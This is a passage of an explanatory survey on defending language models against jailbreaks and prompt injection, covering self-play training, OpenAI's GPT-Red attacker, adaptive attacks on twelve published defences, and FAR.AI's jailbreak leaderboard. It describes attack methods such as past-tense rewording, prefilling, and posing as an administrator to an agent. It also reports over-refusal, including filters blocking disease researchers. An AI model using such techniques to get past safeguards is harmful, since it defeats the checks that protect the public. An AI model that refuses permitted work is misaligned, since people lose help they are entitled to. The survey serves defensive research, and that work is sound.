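One group of tasks contains lookalikes. A prompt might mention a password but state that it isn't confidential, in which case refusing to give it counts as a failure. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with and without this group:

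| Training tasks | Obeys the higher-ranking instruction | Passes over-refusal tests | Safe responses | Helpful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| Without lookalikes | 95.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% | 61.3% |

Few developers would choose to leave out the lookalikes, because doing so improved each safety measure by less than two points and reduced helpfulness by 16 points.

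The training also helped with problems that no program had graded. When the system prompt included a safety policy, the model's rate of unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model resisted every attack in an internal set of prompt injections, up from 44%, although those attacks were fixed in advance. Its answers to ordinary questions became slightly less popular, winning 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

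In a harder test, Guo and colleagues offered bounties to 127 people who could revise their attacks as they went. The testers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model. Against the trained model, they made more attempts per task but succeeded on only 11.7%. Adding a second model to check the responses lowered the rate to 7.1%. But when the researchers trained a new attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily.

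### Quick fixes and better answers

Retraining a large model for each new jailbreak would be slow. *Rapid Response* (2024) tests a faster method, in which a developer watches for new jailbreaks and reacts after seeing only a few examples of each. A language model writes many prompts similar to the examples, a step called proliferation. The developer then uses these prompts to train a guard, a separate model that screens prompts. The method greatly reduced the success of jailbreaks like the examples, and also of some that differed from them, but refusals of harmless requests rose modestly. Proliferation was important for blocking new variants.

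The method doesn't stop the first attackers. It also depends on someone noticing the attacks, which is difficult if an attacker keeps a jailbreak private. If a prompt gets past the guard, the main model is as vulnerable as before.

Developers can also change what counts as a good response. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a reasoning model learns the text of the safety rules and practises applying them in its chain of thought before it answers. A rule can cover cases that no training example shows. But the benefit depends on whether the reasoning affects the answer. Ri and colleagues found that in four open models, the reasoning seldom changed whether the model refused.

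With safe completions, a later method, OpenAI judges the model's response instead of the user's request. A question about how a type of lock fails could come from a burglar or from someone locked out of their house, and a model that can only comply or refuse will give one of them the wrong response. OpenAI instead rewards the model for being as helpful as it can without giving dangerous detail. The model might explain in general terms why the lock is weak and suggest a locksmith. Paulus and colleagues train for a similar behavior, which they call deflection, in which the model answers a harmful request with safe information on a related subject.

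### Training attacker and defender together

In the *IH-Challenge* training, only the defender's weights changed, while Padmakumar and colleagues trained only the attacker. In self-play, both learn at once. Liu and colleagues describe this as a game in which a reward model gives each exchange a score r, negative if the response is unsafe. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it:

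min over attackers of max over defenders of E[r]

They prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the defender responds safely to every prompt. The defender can score zero by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If some prompt gave the defender a negative score, the attacker would gain by sending only that prompt, and the game wouldn't be at equilibrium.

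The theorem gives training a sensible goal but guarantees little about any actual model. An equilibrium requires an attacker that can find any prompt that works, which again means solving the inner maximization problem. The theorem also defines "safe" as safe according to the reward model.

Liu and colleagues use one model as both attacker and defender. Half of the requests the attacker rewrites are harmless but resemble harmful ones. The attacker also wins if the defender refuses one of these, so the defender can't succeed by refusing everything. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%.

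Self-play also produced a stronger defender than training on a fixed set of attacks did. On disguised harmful requests from the *WildTeaming* dataset, self-play reduced a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's failure rate from 74% to 37%, while training on the fixed set reduced it to 51%.

Paulus and colleagues disagree with two parts of this design. They keep the attacker and defender as separate models, because a model that can write harmful attacks on request is unsafe. They also argue that the two sides' rewards shouldn't be exact opposites. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish. In their version, the attacker earns a reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

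They compared both methods on Qwen2.5-7B, with attacks that adapted to each model:

| Attack | Success on the original model | After Liu and colleagues' method | After Paulus and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Tree of Attacks | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

The new method is much stronger against readable attacks, the kind its attacker writes, but no better against gibberish. R2D2 had the reverse pattern because it trained on gibberish. Neither self-play method eliminated over-refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, compliance with disguised harmless requests fell from 98.8% to about 70% with Paulus and colleagues' method and 73% with Liu and colleagues'.

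It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from training the attacker. When Paulus and colleagues stopped the attacker from improving, one set of fixed jailbreaks succeeded 16.6% of the time, up from 8.5%, while the success rate of another set hardly changed. Switching the judge from comparisons to separate scores hurt the results more.

### How GPT-Red trains

By December 2025, OpenAI was using attackers trained with reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, applies self-play on a far larger scale. It started from the weights of GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call this training run the largest yet documented for safety.

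GPT-Red's training tasks come mostly from ordinary work that OpenAI already uses to train agents, such as searching the web, reading email and writing code. GPT-Red can change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, for example the body of an email or a region of a web page. It can't change the user's instructions or how a tool works. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it is about to replace.

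GPT-Red can test an attack before submitting it. It writes the attack to a file and calls a query tool, which inserts the text in the right place and runs the defender. The tool returns what the defender did, along with judges' comments and often the probabilities of the defender's tokens. GPT-Red can also write code that generates and tests many versions. In one exercise, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers. In an experiment with a different attacker model, revising attacks with this tool succeeded on more test cases than the same number of independent tries, and the gap widened with more tries.

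Each round of self-play goes as follows:

1. The program selects a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal, such as making the defender upload private data.
2. GPT-Red experiments with the query tool and submits one final attack.
3. Automatic checks decide whether the attack obeys the rules. If it doesn't, GPT-Red earns nothing.
4. The program inserts a valid attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
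5. Graders score the attacker and the defender.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

For hidden injections, GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack achieves its goal, while the defender earns one only if it ignores the attack and finishes the user's task. Suppose a user wants a summary of their inbox and one email contains a planted command. The attacker wins if the defender obeys the command, and the defender wins if it ignores the command and writes the summary. A defender that refuses to read any email blocks the attack but earns no reward, which discourages over-refusal.

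Without the validity checks, GPT-Red would learn to score well with invalid attacks. Programs and judge models reject attacks that are too long, have the wrong format or change something a real attacker couldn't reach. In jailbreak tasks, they also reject prompts in which the attacker supplies the harmful content and only asks for a translation. Some invalid attacks still got through. In one task, the system prompt banned emojis and symbols. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grader reported a violation.

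In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often ended up relying on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders, including some especially resistant to different kinds of attack. No single trick works on all of them, so the attacker has to probe each one for weaknesses. In a test with nine defenders, attacks found on one often failed on the others, which shows that the attacker had learned to adapt.

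The researchers also tested whether training the attacker affects the defender. They trained a smaller GPT-5 model against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker with the query tool and an attacker that learned through self-play. Training against the self-play attacker produced the most robust defender on held-out tests of direct injection.

GPT-Red's attacks also worked outside its training tasks. Wallace and colleagues tested it against GPT-5.1 on the late-2025 contest scenarios. OpenAI reports in an accompanying post that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. It also attacked an AI agent that manages a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

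### What GPT-Red's attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red to write attacks for the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues ranked one set of attacks by how often each succeeded against a defender model, then used the weaker half for training and the stronger half for testing. This split tested whether GPT-5.6 could resist attacks harder than those it had trained on, while a random split would have tested it only on attacks of about the same difficulty. They also held out some datasets and all of agentic coding from training.

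| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Who or what wrote them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half, held-out datasets and agentic coding | GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89%, depending on the set |
| New attacks on the late-2025 contest scenarios | GPT-Red, with its query tool | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Original attacks from that contest | People | None succeeded |
| Forged reasoning | An earlier attacker that specialised in it | Resisted 95.9% |

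The comparable figure for GPT-5.1 on forged reasoning was 5.2%, so an attack that nearly always worked now nearly always fails. GPT-5.1 had trained on the instruction hierarchy but not on attacks from a strong automated attacker. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate GPT-Red's contribution. The experiment with the smaller model is better evidence that self-play itself helps.

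In the first row of the table, up to almost half of the attacks in a set still worked, but these attacks had already succeeded on other models, and the test left out the separate safeguards that surround a model in a real product. The figure of under 4% is an average over attempts, so it doesn't show how many scenarios a persistent attacker could eventually break.

GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, on attacks that build up over several turns and on attacks hidden in images. The results mainly concern prompt injection and give little reason to expect similar progress against someone who wants dangerous instructions from the model. OpenAI says that it tested for over-refusal and that GPT-5.6's normal abilities were unaffected, but its post gives no figures for either.

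OpenAI also designed and ran all of these tests, and most of the attacks came from GPT-Red or its predecessors. A model trained on thousands of one attacker's prompts may have learned to resist that attacker's usual methods. People wrote the contest attacks, but those were several months old and aimed at earlier models.

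## How well the fixes hold against new attacks

A fix can stop the prompt that exposed a failure, stop the whole family of prompts it belongs to, or make every kind of attack harder to find. Developers want the last, but many published results show only that old attacks no longer work.

### Testing a fix

Each outcome needs its own test. The developer resends the known prompt many times to see whether it still works. They test the rest of its family with held-out variants that differ from the training examples in topic, language or style. To find out whether attacks have become harder, they run an adaptive attack, in which people or programs that know how the fix works search for new prompts from scratch, and record how many attempts, hours or dollars the search takes.

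Suppose a developer tries two fixes for the same jailbreak and gets these invented results:

| Test | Before | After fix A | After fix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the known prompt | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Success rate of held-out variants | 85% | 4% | 4% |
| Attempts a new search needs | 40 | 45 | 4,000 |

The fixes look equally good until someone attacks the model again. Fix A only makes the attacker switch to a different family of prompts, which takes almost no extra effort.

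The cost of an attack can be written down simply. If it costs c to test one candidate prompt, and a share s of the candidates works, the first success costs c/s on average. An attacker who knows several methods will use the cheapest, so

cost of breaking the model = the smallest c/s among the attacker's methods

If token swapping finds a jailbreak for $50 and role play finds one for $80, a fix that raises the cost of token swapping to $50,000 raises the cost of breaking the model to only $80, because attackers can switch to role play. Tests of a fix therefore have to include methods that the developer didn't train against, although they can't include methods that nobody has thought of yet.

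### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* applied this kind of test to 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used gradients, reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, and human attackers. They chose the methods that seemed most promising for each defence and checked the successful attacks by hand.

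Three of the defences train the model on known attacks. Meta-SecAlign had reported that prompt injections succeeded 2% of the time, but the new attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The other two, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, failed in every case tested. A defence that adds an optimised system prompt to stop jailbreaks failed 98% of the time. Data Sentinel, which checks for injections with a secret key, also failed in every case.

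These figures come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. But the researchers also tested seven defences on the same agent tasks with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, allowing the search up to 800 queries per task:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
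| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which change the wording around untrusted text, made almost no difference. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks for suspicious repeated actions. The other four defences are filters meant to recognise attacks.

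PIGuard and MELON both stopped the fixed attack completely, so a developer who ran only that test would have thought the problem solved. PIGuard did make attacks harder. The search failed on 29% of tasks and needed more than three times as many queries on the rest. But PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. The researchers say they were not trying to measure how hard each defence is to break, but 46 queries is little effort for an attacker.

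The results for GPT-5 Mini show the problem with fixed tests even more clearly. The fixed attack never worked on this model, even with no defence, while the adaptive search succeeded on 75% of tasks. A developer who tested only with the fixed attack could have added a useless defence and reported a perfect score.

The human attackers came from a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

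The contest organisers also ran each scenario with and without a defence, which hints at how much work a defence adds for attackers. Attempts succeeded less often on five of six models when MELON was switched on, and the success rate on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard, attempts succeeded more often on five of six models. Each comparison covers a single scenario, and participants kept resubmitting working attacks to shorten them, so small differences mean little. Still, MELON seems to have made participants work harder, although they broke it 69 times.

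The researchers draw a lesson from image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Searching for new attacks during training did help, but only against the kinds of attack that the search covered. This supports the self-play methods that developers now use, but it also suggests that those methods will fail against kinds of attack that their search doesn't cover.

The researchers left out plan-then-execute systems because attacks on most of the chosen tasks were bound to fail against them. In these systems, the agent chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so an injected command can't add a new action. This limits the kinds of work they can do, since an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do next. But for the tasks they can handle, their protection doesn't depend on recognising attacks.

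### Fixes that don't generalise

A model trained to refuse one family of prompts can still comply with another that differs only slightly. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used a language model to reword harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, but when each request was reworded 20 times, it complied at least once for 88% of them. Some of that increase comes from having 20 tries, but questions about the future worked less well, so the tense itself mattered.

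When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense, it learned to resist them. This family of attacks was therefore easy to block once somebody had noticed it. The original safety training had not carried over from one tense to another, even though the subject matter was the same.

It is hard to know how much such failures come from the vagueness of language and of "harm". The board game Go avoids both problems, because its rules are exact and nobody needs a judge to decide who won. The best Go programs are also far stronger than any person. Yet researchers found that a simple "cyclic" strategy could beat KataGo, the leading program. The attacker gets the program to build a ring of stones and then captures it.

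Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of fixing this. In each case, they trained a new attacker against the defended program:

| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions that people had built from the known attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

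Some of the defences stopped the original attack. But most of the reliable new attacks were other versions of the same cyclic strategy, so the defended programs had not learned to counter the strategy in general. Nine rounds of retraining were not enough to protect against one family of attacks in a game with exact rules, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to protect against every family in ordinary language.

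The comparison with Go has limits. An attacker can play a frozen Go program as often as they like, but a company can ban a user who keeps sending suspicious prompts. A chatbot can also refuse a request or pass the conversation to a person, while a Go program has to keep playing. The Go results are therefore better evidence of how well neural networks generalise from attacks than of how secure a monitored service can be.

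### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Since July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI has published a leaderboard that compares leading models' safeguards under the same attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most adapted from public sources. The blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

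They tested the combinations on harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination had to succeed on at least half of a small sample of requests to stay in the test. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it then succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak in the random search |
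|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The judge wrongly flagged only 2.3% of safe responses but missed 23.6% of successful attacks, so the true number of successes is probably higher. The expert's combinations were over ten times as likely to work as random ones, but both sets tended to succeed on the same models and domains. A developer can therefore use a random search, which takes little effort, to find where models are vulnerable.

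The average costs divide spending by the number of jailbreaks found, but an attacker needs only one and has to check that it is reliable. When Timm and colleagues allowed for this, and for near-duplicates among the jailbreaks, the estimates rose to between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the cost for Grok in the cyber domain and calls cyber the model's weakest domain. In the adjusted estimates, however, cyber was the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok was jailbroken.

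The post also says that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain. The full report found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and the random search found none there for any model. This may be because developers have worked to protect against biological weapons.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,200, if one exists. None of the 1,000 random combinations it tried worked. By the usual statistical rule for such a result, at most about three in 1,000 combinations work, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333. The estimate is the same for every model and domain where the random search found nothing, so it reflects the size of the search and doesn't show which of the two models is stronger. It also applies only to attackers who try combinations at random.

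None of the attacks adapted to the model's responses. The researchers left out adaptive methods because of their cost, but noted that these can be especially effective against the most robust models. If a model fails on the leaderboard, that is strong evidence of weakness, but passing is much weaker evidence of strength because an adaptive attack might still succeed.

Other findings from the same summer support this reading. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June because of a serious cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic restored access on July 1 after addressing it. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later and found no serious jailbreaks.

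Researchers at Cisco also got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, as Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. Success rates reached 88%. These results don't contradict FAR.AI's, because Cisco's researchers steered each conversation gradually, while FAR.AI sent fixed prompts and follow-ups.

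When FAR.AI compared two versions of Grok, the expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. Whatever the developers changed for biology evidently didn't protect against the same techniques in chemistry or explosives.

### Open-weight models and newer releases

Some developers haven't even blocked known prompts. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, in May 2026. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three jailbreaks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. Each took between 15 and 150 minutes of work. The quickest was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model that still worked unchanged.

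Kimi K3.1 Pro gave similar results in November. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that it complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but with up to 99.4% when they began its answer with the same short text each time. This attack is called prefilling, and two years earlier Qi and colleagues had used 256 training examples to make a small model much less vulnerable to it. The same training may not work as well on a much larger model, but the result suggests that published fixes don't always reach new models.

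Developers can't patch an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. They can release a better version, but anyone can keep using the old one with the old jailbreak. Struppek and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken.

How much harm a weak safeguard allows depends on what the model can do. NIST reports that in a joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits. But the model completed an average of only 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

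Newer closed models also differ in how well they resist jailbreaks. In the November 2026 results of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single jailbreak attempt on requests about chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second, though the real chance varies between requests.

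### Filters around the model

Most of these tests of closed models measured a whole system. A company that runs its own model can add classifiers that block dangerous prompts or answers. Developers can quickly retrain an input classifier when a new jailbreak appears, as with the guard in *Rapid Response*. An output classifier can help when the attacker disguises the request, because the attacker usually still wants a readable answer. Developers can also monitor the model's written reasoning and its activations.

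Suppose a model complies with 5% of attacks, and a classifier misses 10% of harmful answers. If the two fail independently, the system fails on 0.5% of attacks. But if the attacks that get past the model also get past the classifier half the time, the system fails on 2.5%. An adaptive attacker looks for prompts that defeat both, so multiplying the two rates usually makes the system look safer than it is.

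Researchers disagree about how much these layers can achieve. *The Attacker Moves Second* concludes that adding more filters doesn't solve the problem, since its attacks got past every filter tested, even when several worked together. Timm and colleagues recommend layers as the main remedy, and attribute the resistance of Claude and GPT to more than a year of work on such layers. The evidence conflicts less than these conclusions do, because the filters in the first study were mostly small text classifiers, and some attacks received the filter's confidence score as feedback. Companies can hide that score and use stronger classifiers. But nobody outside the companies behind Claude and GPT has shown how much of the two models' resistance comes from filters and how much from training.

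Like safety training, filters can block harmless requests. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, when such researchers need quick answers.

A system can therefore be much more robust than the model inside it. The AI Safety Newsletter describes Claude Mythos, which Anthropic offered privately to trusted organisations, as Fable 5 without the safeguards. FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 does not show how Mythos would respond to the same prompts. If a model's weights are open, an attacker can run it without any filter. Only the safeguards inside the model remain, and the attacker can alter those too.

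### Whether patching is endless

Several kinds of evidence support the view that patching is endless. Theoretical results suggest that some attacks will remain as long as a model keeps any tendency to behave badly. Defended Go programs lost to new versions of an old attack, and adaptive attackers broke nearly all the defences they tested. A single successful attack may be enough to enable a catastrophic use.

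The number of remaining attacks matters less, however, if they are hard to find. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given soon after GPT-5 came out, Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported that the institute had found jailbreaks for every system it tested, but that the time needed to find them had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours to find, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI similarly reports finding that GPT-5 had stronger safeguards than OpenAI's earlier o3.

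As in the public contests, a model's general ability did not reliably predict its resistance, so these gains seem to come from work on safeguards. Davies measured universal jailbreaks, which a user can rely on through the many exchanges that a harmful project requires. Making them harder to find is therefore more meaningful than reducing the number of offensive replies.

Making a jailbreak more expensive to find helps more if the jailbreak is blocked quickly. If one costs $14,000 to find and works for a week before the developer blocks it, the attacker pays $2,000 per day of use. If the developer notices and blocks it within a day, the attacker pays $14,000 for at most a day of use and also risks losing the account. Quick detection can therefore help as much as making the model harder to jailbreak. On an open-weight model, the attacker pays once and can use the jailbreak for as long as the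 model is useful.

Attacks can also become less expensive, because AI agents now design better attack programs with less human work, and reusing a public jailbreak costs almost nothing. A cost of $14,000 would deter a bored teenager but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. Attackers can also switch to another model, so even an excellent safeguard protects the public only from harms that weaker models can't help cause.

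The evidence suggests that making attacks harder is real progress, provided that the tests allow attackers to adapt. A 40-fold increase in the time an expert needs is a large improvement even if the expert still succeeds, because it gives the developer more chances to notice the attack and stops many casual attackers. But the endless-patching view is right that no fixed list of blocked prompts can show that a model is safe, and it describes open-weight models particularly well.

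Whether a model is hard enough to attack depends on how much damage it could do, which has also been rising. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
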